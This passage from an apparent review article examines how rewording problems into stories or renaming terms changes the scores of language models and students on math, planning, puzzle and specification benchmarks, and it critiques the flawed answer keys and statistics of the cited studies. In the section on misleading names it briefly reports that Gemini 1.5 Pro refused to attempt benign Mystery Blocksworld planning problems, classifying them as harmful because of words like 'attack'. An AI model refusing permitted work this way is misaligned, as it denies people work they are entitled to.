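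- All three are multiples of 3, but only one is a multiple of 9. Dividing everything by 3 and repeating the argument gives another 354,294.
- All three are multiples of 9. Now the only condition is that the three numbers, divided by 9, add up to a multiple of 3, which gives 81 × 81 × 27 = 177,147.

The total is 885,735, so the answer to the original is 735.

A strict reader of the story has to remove every triple that contains 729. If 729 is in a given position, there are 4,131 ways to choose the other two numbers. Multiplying by the three positions counts triples with more than one 729 repeatedly, so the corrected total is 3 × 4,131 − 3 × 27 + 1 = 12,313 triples. Subtracting them leaves 873,422, and the answer becomes 422.

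This is answer drift, since the answer key still has 735. A model gets 735 if it takes "below" to include the threshold, or if it recognizes the AIME problem and remembers the answer. A model that reads "below" literally is marked wrong. The check with GPT-5 and Gemini would have missed the mistake if those models also took "below" to include the threshold.

The drone story is only one of the problems with hidden values. The scenario version of the same problem keeps the condition that values "do not exceed 729". GPT-5 solved seven fewer problems with hidden values than in the original 2025 set, so one faulty story can't explain its loss, let alone the average loss over both years.

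Similar slips may be common when models write stories, though. In *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026), seven language models rewrote general mathematical statements in a more concrete form. They narrowed the range of cases covered in 28.3% of the rewrites and widened it in 0.3%. Losing the 729 is a narrowing of this kind. The most capable model narrowed statements the least, and the paper presents evidence that instructions don't solve the problem.

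Machine-checked proofs could catch some of these errors, but not yet for problems this hard. *RePro* reports that when three earlier methods automatically rewrote problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, the answer key was correct for only 80% to 87% of them. *RePro*'s own method keeps only problems with a verified proof, and it produced too few usable rewrites of AIME problems to be practical.

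### Did the models misread the story or fail at the mathematics?

Cao and colleagues attribute most of the failures to formulation, the step of turning the story into a mathematical problem. They had GPT-5 classify the mistakes that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on AIME stories, and about 80% were formulation errors. They included only stories whose original problem the same model had solved. This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many cases where the mathematics was too hard, which raises the share of formulation errors. If a story was faulty, the resulting mistake would also count as the model's formulation error.

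That seems to have happened in the one failure printed in full, a story about two rectangular platforms. The Alpha Pad is 107 meters long and 16 wide, and the Echo Deck is 184 meters long and 17 wide. The right side of the Alpha Pad and the front edge of the Echo Deck lie along the same straight track. The listed answer, 104, requires the Alpha Pad's 107-meter side and the Echo Deck's 184-meter side to be on the track, so "long" must mean front to back for the Alpha Pad and left to right for the Echo Deck. R1 measured length from front to back for both, which put the Echo Deck's 17-meter side on the track, and it got about 60.5.

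R1's reading of "long" is the more consistent one. R1 could have detected that its layout doesn't put the corners along the track in the order they are listed, but nothing in the story specifies that the list follows the track.

Even the intended reading allows two answers. The distance is 104 meters if the platforms are on opposite sides of the track and about 106.9 meters if they are on the same side. The original problem has the same ambiguity, but anyone who knows that AIME answers are whole numbers will choose 104. The construction-site setting gives no reason to expect a whole number.

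Cao and colleagues describe another failure that is also partly due to the story's wording. R1 didn't work out that a gear needs at least 10 seconds per rotation. It had to infer this from the condition that the *time* for one rotation "must not exceed six rotations per minute", which compares a time with a speed.

### Testing formulation separately

Cao and colleagues also asked models to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story, then used o1-mini to judge whether the result was equivalent to the original. Its judgments matched human ones in over 90% of the cases they checked, all of which came from two Qwen3 models.

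GPT-5 formulated the problems correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% for Qwen3-32B and 42.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model. GPT-5's average combines scores of 80.0% to 93.3% on the three scenario sets with 76.7% and 66.7% on the two hidden-values sets, where a model has to solve the small problems before it can write down the full problem correctly.

Two further measures relate a model's formulation to its final answer. *Necessity* is the share of correctly answered stories that the model also formulated correctly, and *sufficiency* is the share of correctly formulated stories that it also answered correctly. GPT-5 averaged 85.6% on necessity and 82.7% on sufficiency. Cao and colleagues conclude that correct formulation is a prerequisite for a correct answer.

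GPT-5's published percentages on the 120 AIME stories can be turned back into numbers of stories:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation judged correct | 78 | 17 |
| Formulation judged wrong | 15 | 10 |

GPT-5 answered 82% of the stories correctly when o1-mini judged its formulation right, and 60% when o1-mini judged it wrong. So a correct formulation helps, but unless many of o1-mini's verdicts are mistaken, it can't be strictly necessary. GPT-5 also produced the formulation and the solution in separate responses, so it may have interpreted a story correctly in one and incorrectly in the other.

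The table also suggests that for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, solving the problems was at least as much of an obstacle as formulating them. Of its 27 wrong answers, 17 were on stories it had formulated correctly. On the scenario versions alone, it was 8 of 11. This doesn't contradict the 80% figure, which is for other models and excludes problems they couldn't solve in their original form.

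*How Far Are We?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about contests in mathematical modeling, where entrants turn an open-ended practical question into mathematics and solve it. Compared with human experts, language models understood the problems well but struggled to solve their mathematical models, write the code and check the results. However, these problems have no single correct formulation, so "understanding" one is a looser standard than producing a formulation equivalent to an AIME problem.

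### Training on stories

Cao and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning three Qwen3 base models on 50,000 mathematics problems, on stories made from the same problems, or on both. These are the results for the largest, with 14 billion parameters:

| Training | 2024 original | 2024 scenario | 2024 hidden values | 2025 original | 2025 scenario | 2025 hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
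| None | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Original problems | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Stories | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

Training on stories raised accuracy on stories more than training on the original problems did. It also raised accuracy on the original AIME problems about as much as on the stories, so the rewording gap on scenarios didn't shrink. Training on both reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 4.0 on AIME 2024 and from 16.5 to 12.6 on AIME 2025.

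The improvement may come from the solutions used in training rather than the everyday content. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to the original problems, whereas Qwen3-32B apparently wrote those to the stories. Another Qwen3 model may learn more easily from Qwen3-32B's solutions, which would explain why the model trained on stories also did better on problems without a story. Using the same model to write both sets of solutions would settle this.

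No human checked the training stories. Cao and colleagues kept a story if Qwen3-32B's answer to it matched the answer to the original problem, and the drone story could pass that test.

They also trained models only to turn stories back into the original problems, which another model then solved. This lowered scores sharply. Qwen3-14B averaged 57.7% when it solved the stories directly, and 56.2% when it restated each story first without being trained to do so. After training on restatement, the score was 24.6%.

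Cao and colleagues infer that formulation is hard to learn from pairs of stories and problems. It may also be that the training examples went straight from story to finished problem and so taught the models to restate a story without thinking it through. A similar division of labor worked perfectly in the syllogism competition, but there the language model only had to choose among a few standard forms.

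Zhang and colleagues found that restating a problem before solving it can lower scores even when the restatement is accurate. They tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on mathematics, logic and programming problems. One of their three kinds of rewriting removes the narrative and states the quantities and relations explicitly, in symbols if necessary. When GPT-4o chose how to rewrite each problem from its text alone, accuracy fell by 5.6%, even though checks had filtered out rewrites that changed the problem. A rule based on what had worked for earlier problems raised accuracy by 11.0% on the problems it selected. Removing the narrative helped most with questions about causes and explanations.

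### Models after GPT-5

Nobody seems to have published ContextMATH scores for models newer than GPT-5, so the scores above may not reflect current performance. The best models have almost no room left to improve on the problems in their original form. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME, and MathArena no longer uses the exam to test leading models.

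The closest later evidence comes from *Magenta* (2026), in which a language model reworded all 30 problems of AIME 2026 without adding a scenario. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B's score fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a difference of three. Both models solved every problem in both versions when they worked with Magenta, a system that combines a model's reasoning with proof checking in Lean.

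A new run of ContextMATH would also need newer problems. In tests for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, set to low effort, had probably memorized the answers to two AIME 2025 problems. It answered both correctly using about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning, but used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026.

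## School word problems and real-world sense

Psychologists have measured how rewording affects students in school algebra, which is much easier than the competition problems in ContextMATH. In *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, Koedinger and Nathan (2004) gave American high school students matched story problems and equations, and the students did better on the stories. Most of the 67 high school teachers in an earlier survey had predicted the opposite.

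### Why students did better on stories

Each problem came in three versions. This is one of them, slightly shortened:

| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| Story | Ted multiplied his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, added his $66 in tips and got $81.90. What is his wage? |
| Word equation | I multiply some number by 6, add 66 and get 81.9. What is the number? |
| Equation | x × 6 + 66 = 81.90 |

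The word equation is a control. It uses ordinary language, like the story, but has no everyday content.

Students had 18 minutes for eight problems and could not use calculators. The table shows how many they solved in each of two studies:

| | 76 students | 171 students |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 66% | 70% |
| Word equation | 62% | 61% |
| Equation | 43% | 42% |

The rewording gap was therefore −23 points in the first study and −28 in the second. Most of it came from replacing symbols with words, since scores on stories and word equations did not differ significantly overall in either study. The everyday content helped mainly with decimal problems, where students solved 64% of the stories and 47% of the word equations. Part of the reason was that thinking about money kept them from adding dollars to cents.

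Koedinger and Nathan explain the advantage in two ways. Many students couldn't read the equations, and they left 26% of them blank, compared with 8% of the problems in words. The stories also led students to a more reliable method. On half of the stories like Ted's, they worked backwards, here by subtracting 66 from 81.90 and dividing the remaining 15.90 by 6 to get $2.65. They did this on only 13% of the equations. Working backwards gave the right answer 69% of the time, while manipulating symbols did so 51% of the time. (Students may have chosen to work backwards on easier problems, though.)

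### When equations are easier

Younger children can show the opposite pattern. In an earlier study that Koedinger and Nathan cite, first graders solved 6 − 2 every time, but only 27% could work out how many fewer marbles John has than Mary.

Harder algebra also reverses the result. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, tested 153 students in college algebra courses on six problems:

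| Story | Equation | Solved the story | Solved the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a donut | 7X + 0.12 = 2.57 | 80% | 79% |
| Waiter's wage | 6X + 46 = 65.50 | 71% | 80% |
| Lottery prize shared by a family | (X − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | 83% | 23% |
| Boys and girls in a class | X + (X + 6) = 38 | 54% | 71% |
| Jeans at a 15% discount | X − 0.15X = 38.24 | 4% | 29% |
| Two currency exchanges | 5.7X − 22 = 5.4X | 5% | 41% |

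In the last three problems, the unknown appears twice, so a student can't just work backwards. The buyer of the jeans paid $38.24 after a discount of 15% of the original price, which is the number to find. Students did no better on stories that spelled out each step of the calculation, so unfamiliarity with discounts is probably not the main reason for the low scores. The currency story is also confusingly worded, because students have to find when the "charges" from two stores are the same, although one store charges no fee and the equation compares how many francs the customer receives.

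On the three simpler problems, students did better on the stories overall only because of the lottery problem. Without it, they averaged about 76% on the stories and 80% on the equations. Koedinger and colleagues point out that the lottery equation has a form rarely found in textbooks. A second experiment, with stronger students at Carnegie Mellon University, gave more consistent results. Students scored 6 to 12 points higher on the story version of both simpler problems and on the equation version of all three harder ones.

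### Do language models find stories easier?

Koedinger and Nathan attributed the students' trouble with equations to a lack of practice, and expected the advantage of story problems to shrink in countries such as Singapore, where children use letters for unknowns earlier. Language models are trained on many equations, so by the same reasoning they shouldn't have the same trouble.

In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) applied the same three versions to 85 algebra problems from a 1981 collection. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. The models either gave only a final answer or wrote Python code to calculate it. The answer-only condition also included a fourth version, with the same story but different numbers.

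Models often got a problem right in one version and wrong in another, but Nath and colleagues call the gaps in average accuracy "modest". Writing code narrowed the gap between versions for some models and widened it for others, including Llama.

The study's significance tests compare answers with code within each version, so they don't show whether stories or equations are easier. The difference was significant for stories and equations but not for word equations. Even for stories, the reported effect size (Cramér's V of 0.073) corresponds to at most about 7 percentage points. The published statistics also imply about 2,500 answers per version, but 85 problems, five models and two conditions make only 850. If the extra answers are repeated runs, they add little information, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output nearly the same each time. If each answer were counted once,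 none of the differences would be significant.

One of the stories is also less clear than its equation. George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the trip takes six hours. The question is how far he went. The equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives the one-way distance, about 15.7 miles, but a reader could reasonably answer with the round-trip distance, about 31.3 miles.

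Strict rules about the form of an answer can also affect scores. Most of Gemini's failures with code came from breaking the output rules, not from mathematical errors. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote the numbers in word problems in different forms, such as decimals, fractions and percentages, and at first found a broad drop in accuracy. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring program couldn't read some answers in scientific notation. After a correction, five open models scored between 96.9% and 99.6%. One of them, Mistral Small 4, still had a real weakness with converted units. It scored 69.9% on those problems and was often wrong by an exact power of ten.

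### Training a model to write in three notations

In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an Amazon study, Chung and Toshniwal (2026) also compared symbols with meaningful words, but in the model's output. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, to answer with equations and no explanation. Each question was the same story in every comparison, so these results don't measure a rewording gap.

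In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The table shows the first step of the solution in each notation. The third column gives the accuracy of the model's own final answers, and the fourth gives the accuracy when a program calculates the answers from the model's equations.

| Notation | First step | Model's answer | Calculated from equations |
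|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 100 / 2 = 50 | 67.85% | 67.63% |
| Meaningful names | wallet cost / divisor two = Betty's initial money | 66.41% | 60.50% |
| Bare symbols | v0 / v1 = v2 | 52.46% | 58.91% |

Chung and Toshniwal conclude that meaningful names are crucial for learning the structure of equations, but the last column supports this only weakly. When a program does the arithmetic, meaningful names lead bare symbols by 1.6 points, down from 14, so the names seem to have helped the model more with reaching a final number than with writing correct equations. On a second test, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, the lead was larger, about 6 points. The original model, which could explain its steps in words, scored 83.24% on GSM8K, better than any of the trained versions.

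### When the setting changes the answer

In all the problems above, a solver can forget about the waiter or the wallet after finding the equation, but in some school problems the story still matters after that. In OER Commons' *4.OA.A.3 Solving Multi-Step Problems with Unknown Quantity*, students work out how many buses 79 children need. The scoring guide accepts the equation 79 ÷ 34 = n and gives the answer as 3. Although n is about 2.3, a school can't order a third of a bus, so the solver has to round up.

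Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, describe two stories with the same numbers but different answers. In one, Steve has four planks, each 2.5 meters long, and wants to cut them into 1-meter planks. Dividing the total length by 1 gives 10, but he can cut only two from each plank, so he gets 8. In the other story, he has four containers, each holding 2.5 liters of water, and can fill ten 1-liter bottles.

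Both stories have the same formal version, 4 × 2.5 ÷ 1. A model that answers 10 every time has no rewording gap but is wrong about the planks, while one that correctly answers 8 for the planks would score lower if the tester took the answer key from the formula. Accuracy on the formal version is therefore the wrong standard for such stories, because they test whether a model takes the setting into account.

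Stories like this can get into a benchmark by accident. For *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), GPT-4 turned formal school problems into stories. The researchers checked 245 of the stories by hand and found that 30 (12.2%) no longer had the original answer. The study's automatic check has GPT-4 translate each story back into a formal problem, then compares that problem's answer with the original. The plank story would pass this check if GPT-4 translated it back into 4 × 2.5 ÷ 1.

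Other problems can't be answered from the information given. In the best known, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. In the original 1980 study, 78% of first and second graders calculated an age from these numbers, for example by adding them to get 36. Children may know that this makes no sense but assume that a mathematics problem must have a numerical answer.

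### How models handle planks and captains

Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. They graded the full answers by hand, so a model could get credit for questioning a problem. The table shows the share of acceptable answers on two of their four sets:

| Model | 48 problems from education research | 39 classic problems about realistic thinking |
|---|---|---|
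| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 80.0% |

The first set contains mostly ordinary problems, including 20 from PISA, an international test on which 15-year-olds solved an average of 41% of them. All 240 of o3's answers to this set were acceptable. The second set has 20 problems that require real-world knowledge, like the planks, and 18 nonsensical ones, like the captain's age. (The remaining problem is an ordinary one.)

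Across all four sets, o3 took the setting into account in 85% of its answers to problems that required real-world knowledge. On nonsensical problems, it calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time. In another 16% of cases, it flagged something odd but calculated an answer anyway.

Many of these failures were on nine nonsensical problems from SVAMP, a widely used collection of arithmetic stories that Strohmaier and colleagues had expected to contain only ordinary problems. The published percentages imply that o3 gave unacceptable answers in more than 70% of its attempts at those nine, compared with less than a third for the 18 classic problems, such as the captain's age. The classic problems may be easier to recognize because their questions are plainly unrelated to the data and because they have been in print for decades.

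SVAMP's answer key contains only numbers, so the usual scoring would mark a model wrong for objecting to a nonsensical problem. The instruction in this study, "You're solving a mathematical word problem", may also have encouraged models to calculate something.

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models don't make sense of word problems at all, because they predict text instead of building a picture of the situation. That argument doesn't explain why o3 answered most of the realistic problems correctly. The results fit a narrower claim, that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't always check whether a question makes sense before answering. Newer models still make this mistake when a test is designed to provoke it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) hid impossible premises among irrelevant numbers, and the best of 12 models, Claude Opus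 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. But the researchers selected prompts that had already made a model fail, so the score doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

### Testing whether a model uses the setting

That paper's title refers to a question that spread online in February 2026. If you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? Many models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

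A correct answer doesn't prove that a model thought about the car, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit changes the right choice. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. The table shows how often models chose the more cautious option, such as driving:

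| | When necessary | When unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the study allowed for a nonexistent obstacle more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a perfect score if the test included only questions with an obstacle. The human figures probably overstate people's accuracy slightly, because the same ratings determined which pairs went into the test.

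## Taking familiar names away: planning problems and puzzles

Some researchers reword problems in the opposite direction. They start with familiar words and replace them with misleading or meaningless ones, without changing the rules. Most models do worse after the change, which researchers often take as a sign of memorized answers, but there are other possible reasons. (Renaming the letters in Corr2Cause was a milder change of this kind, since letters have no meaning to lose.)

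### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about a robot hand that rearranges blocks. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B is next to them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan has four steps, shown here with three sets of names. (The random strings are only illustrations.)

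| Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| unstack C A | feast C A | qzv7 C A |
| put-down C | succumb C | m2xk C |
| pick-up A | attack A | wj9t A |
| stack A B | overcome A B | r4hd A B |

The version with misleading names, called Mystery Blocksworld, renames the relations too. According to the word list in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a block on top of another "craves" it, "clear" becomes "province" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The model still gets all the rules in the new words, and a program can check its plan.

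The idea goes back to Drew McDermott, who created an earlier Mystery domain. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) disguises Blocksworld instead, because models had already attempted the ordinary version, which made the two scores easier to compare.

Both versions are part of *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the scores below on 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4's score with random names comes from a second 2023 paper, which has nearly the same title as the one on McDermott's idea. The prompts contained no worked example.

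| Model | Ordinary | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first of these models to reason at length before answering. None of the earlier models reached 5% with misleading names, even with a worked example.

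### Why renaming might lower a score

*PlanBench* attributes the early failures to pattern matching, because reasoning shouldn't depend on names. But renaming can lower a score in at least three ways:

- The model has memorized solutions or typical sequences of moves, and it can't retrieve them without the familiar words.
- Words such as "stack" and "clear" help the model follow what is happening, even in a problem it has never seen.
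- Strange names are harder to tell apart and to copy correctly.

When Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 which Blocksworld term each strange word stood for, it still solved only 10% of the problems. So the loss of meaning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although GPT-4 also had the extra work of translating the words.

A model's mistakes can be more informative than its score. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a model fine-tuned for planning that solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of using the new names. If the odd names were the problem, the model would more likely have garbled them, so this looks like a memorized pattern.

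### Misleading names compared with random ones

Misleading names test whether a model can ignore what words usually mean. Random names have no meaning to ignore, but they also give no help and are harder to copy. Early results suggest that random names cause more trouble, though we might expect the opposite. *PlanBench* reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 with random ones.

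o1-preview also scored higher with misleading names than with random ones, but that comparison has two flaws. The random-name problems were written in PDDL, a formal planning language, while the others were in English, and earlier models had done worse with PDDL. The misleading names had also been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have seen them in training. Valmeekam and colleagues created the random version partly because of that risk.

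Misleading names can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt Mystery Blocksworld because it classified the requests as harmful, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain".

### Newer models lose less

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, changed only the names and kept everything in PDDL. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and an elevator problem. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The table shows how many problems each model solved with ordinary names and with random strings.

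| Model | All 360 problems | Change, in points | 45 Blocksworld problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | −3.9 | 34 → 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | −8.3 | 35 → 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | −14.7 | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | −5.3 | 28 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | −17.8 | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 0 | −5.6 | 3 → 0 |

For comparison, the best conventional planning program solved 234 problems, and changing the names does not affect its results. Each model had one attempt per problem, so small differences such as Gemini 3 Pro's gain on Blocksworld could be due to chance.

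Because the problems were new, the models couldn't have memorized their answers, but they could still have known standard methods for each domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four domains behind the random strings, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognized (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the other four (134, down from 141). This suggests that recognizing a domain didn't make up for the missing names.

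Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced much longer reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may therefore have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens before finishing its answer.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the action and relation names made meaningless:

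| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

They attribute the whole drop to lost meaning, because the shortest plans stayed the same length. But the extra failures were malformed actions and actions the rules didn't allow, and a malformed action may just be a copying mistake. A version with new but sensible names, such as "lift" for "pick-up", would help separate the two explanations.

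Neither study used misleading names, so it is unclear how well recent models handle those.

### Disguised zebra puzzles

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues such as "the Dane drinks tea" to work out who lives in each of five houses, along with each person's house color, drink, cigar and pet. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, present MysteryZebra, which includes disguised versions of two such puzzles that are all over the internet, called "Einstein" and "Zebra". They made three kinds of changes:

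- They put the clues into uniform phrasing but kept all the items.
- They replaced between one and five whole categories, for example drinks with hobbies.
- They kept the categories but replaced every item, for example yellow with azure.

They scored models on the share of the 25 grid cells they filled in correctly. Random placement gets 20% on average.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original "Einstein" puzzle, but their scores fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more of its categories, and were close to 20% when all five were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 held up with one or two new categories and then declined. On the "Zebra" puzzle, GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, 97%, with uniform phrasing. Most models did better with that phrasing than with the original text. With more than two new categories, only R1 did significantly better than chance, and not consistently.

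Replacing items within their categories also lowered the two GPT models' scores on "Einstein" to close to 20%. This change is the most informative because a replacement such as "azure" is an ordinary word and still obviously a color. Lost meaning or odd names can't easily explain such a large drop, so the high scores on the original probably depended on memory.

R1's mistakes are further evidence that it relied on memory. In the puzzles it got wrong after Beyer and Reed replaced some of the categories, it filled in the unchanged rows correctly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. A solver working from the clues has to fill in the rows together, because most clues link two categories.

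Still, the low scores may understate how well the models reason, because the clues are ambiguous. In "Einstein", the green house is "on the left of" the white house, and the official answer depends on reading this as immediately to the left. If the green house can be anywhere to the left, there is at least one more solution, in which the houses are green, blue, yellow, red and white, and their residents are Norwegian, German, Swedish, British and Danish. This solution matches the official grid in only 4 of 25 cells, which is worse than random placement.

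The original "Zebra" puzzle avoids this problem with the word "immediately", but the uniform phrasing leaves it out. Beyer and Reed found that the GPT models often interpreted such clues too loosely, and counted this as an error. A model that has memorized the puzzle can give the official answer however it interprets the clue, so the ambiguity matters most in the disguised versions.

### Disguised probability puzzles

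*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight companies, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on famous probability paradoxes and disguised versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the famous versions, apart from Simpson's paradox, and scored over 20% lower on average on the disguised ones. The lowest scores mostly came from models that weren't using step-by-step reasoning.

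Some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle despite the disguise. Avena and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but Duchnowski and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1 named the textbook problem behind an everyday story.

One of the disguised puzzles shows that recognizing a puzzle can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three.

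In the disguised version, there are two sheep and a car, and you want one particular sheep, the "golden" one. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door you didn't choose that has a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and you see the ordinary sheep. There are three possibilities:

- You chose the golden sheep. The host could only have shown the ordinary one, so this case has a probability of 1/3.
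- You chose the car. The host would have shown the ordinary sheep half the time, so this case has a probability of 1/6.
- You chose the ordinary sheep. This is impossible, because you have just seen it behind another door.

The first case is twice as likely as the second, so you should keep your door. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the classic problem. This mistake suggests that they were recalling the classic answer, which a low score alone wouldn't show. However, the two versions have different correct answers, so a lower score on the disguised one isn't purely an effect of wording.

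### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

In the Natural Number Game, players prove basic facts about whole numbers in the proof language Lean, starting from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled names such as "add" in its 68 problems. Five models attempted the original problems and five increasingly scrambled versions, with five tries at each problem.

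Scrambling significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had no significant effect on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialized in proofs. Li concludes that reasoning models are just as accurate without familiar names. That conclusion may be too strong, because a real drop can fail to reach significance, and GPT-5's result was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

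All five models took longer when the names were scrambled. Li suggests that they had to reconstruct the logical context. Random strings also break into more tokens than ordinary words, so some of the extra time may have gone into writing them out.

None of the models translated the scrambled names back into the originals in their answers. This is weak evidence that they didn't recognize the game, especially for GPT-5, whose full reasoning is hidden.

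Partial scrambling sometimes lowered accuracy more than complete scrambling. Li attributes this to the remaining traces of familiar names distracting the models. Another possibility is that a model "corrects" a slightly misspelled name, and Lean then rejects the proof because the corrected name doesn't exist.

### Separating memory from the cost of new names

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turning English descriptions of computer systems into specifications in TLA+, a formal language that engineers use to find design errors. A program checked each specification. When the researchers replaced the names in 111 tasks with random strings, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2%. A problem with names similar to the one described above explains most of this drop.

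In 78 of these tasks, the checking program requires at least one name that the description never mentions. A model can sometimes guess a conventional name such as "TypeOK", but after renaming it would have to guess a string like "Octvcq". On those 78 tasks, Opus 4.8's score fell from 11.3% to zero.

Bisharat and colleagues also regraded the same answers by how the specified systems behave, regardless of their names. They could do this for 90 tasks. On those tasks, Opus 4.8's loss shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1 (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 7.3), and GPT-5 scored 10.9% with either set of names.

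To measure the effect of memory, they fine-tuned two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Every task was therefore familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B. The table shows how many points renaming cost when they graded by behavior:

| Model | Loss on unseen tasks | Additional loss on seen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
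| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

The models had no memorized answers to the unseen tasks, so the drop in score in that column measures the effect of the new names themselves. The additional drop on seen tasks estimates the effect of memory, which could be zero for both models.

A more sensitive measure does show an effect of memory. Training on a task raised the probability the model assigned to the text of the task's reference solution, and renaming removed about half of that increase.

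Bisharat and colleagues also tried meaningful new names, which helps separate the effect of lost meaning from the difficulty of odd strings. When they graded by name, Opus 4.8 did about equally well with meaningful and random names, so the names' meaning seems to matter little in this test. But the English descriptions still contained most of the words that explain the system, such as "barrier" and "process". Mystery Blocksworld replaces those words too, so lost meaning could have a larger effect there.

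## What else changes when a problem is reworded, and how to control for it

A rewording gap measures the effect of everyday wording only if nothing else changed. Most published comparisons changed something else as well:

| What else can change | Case | Control |
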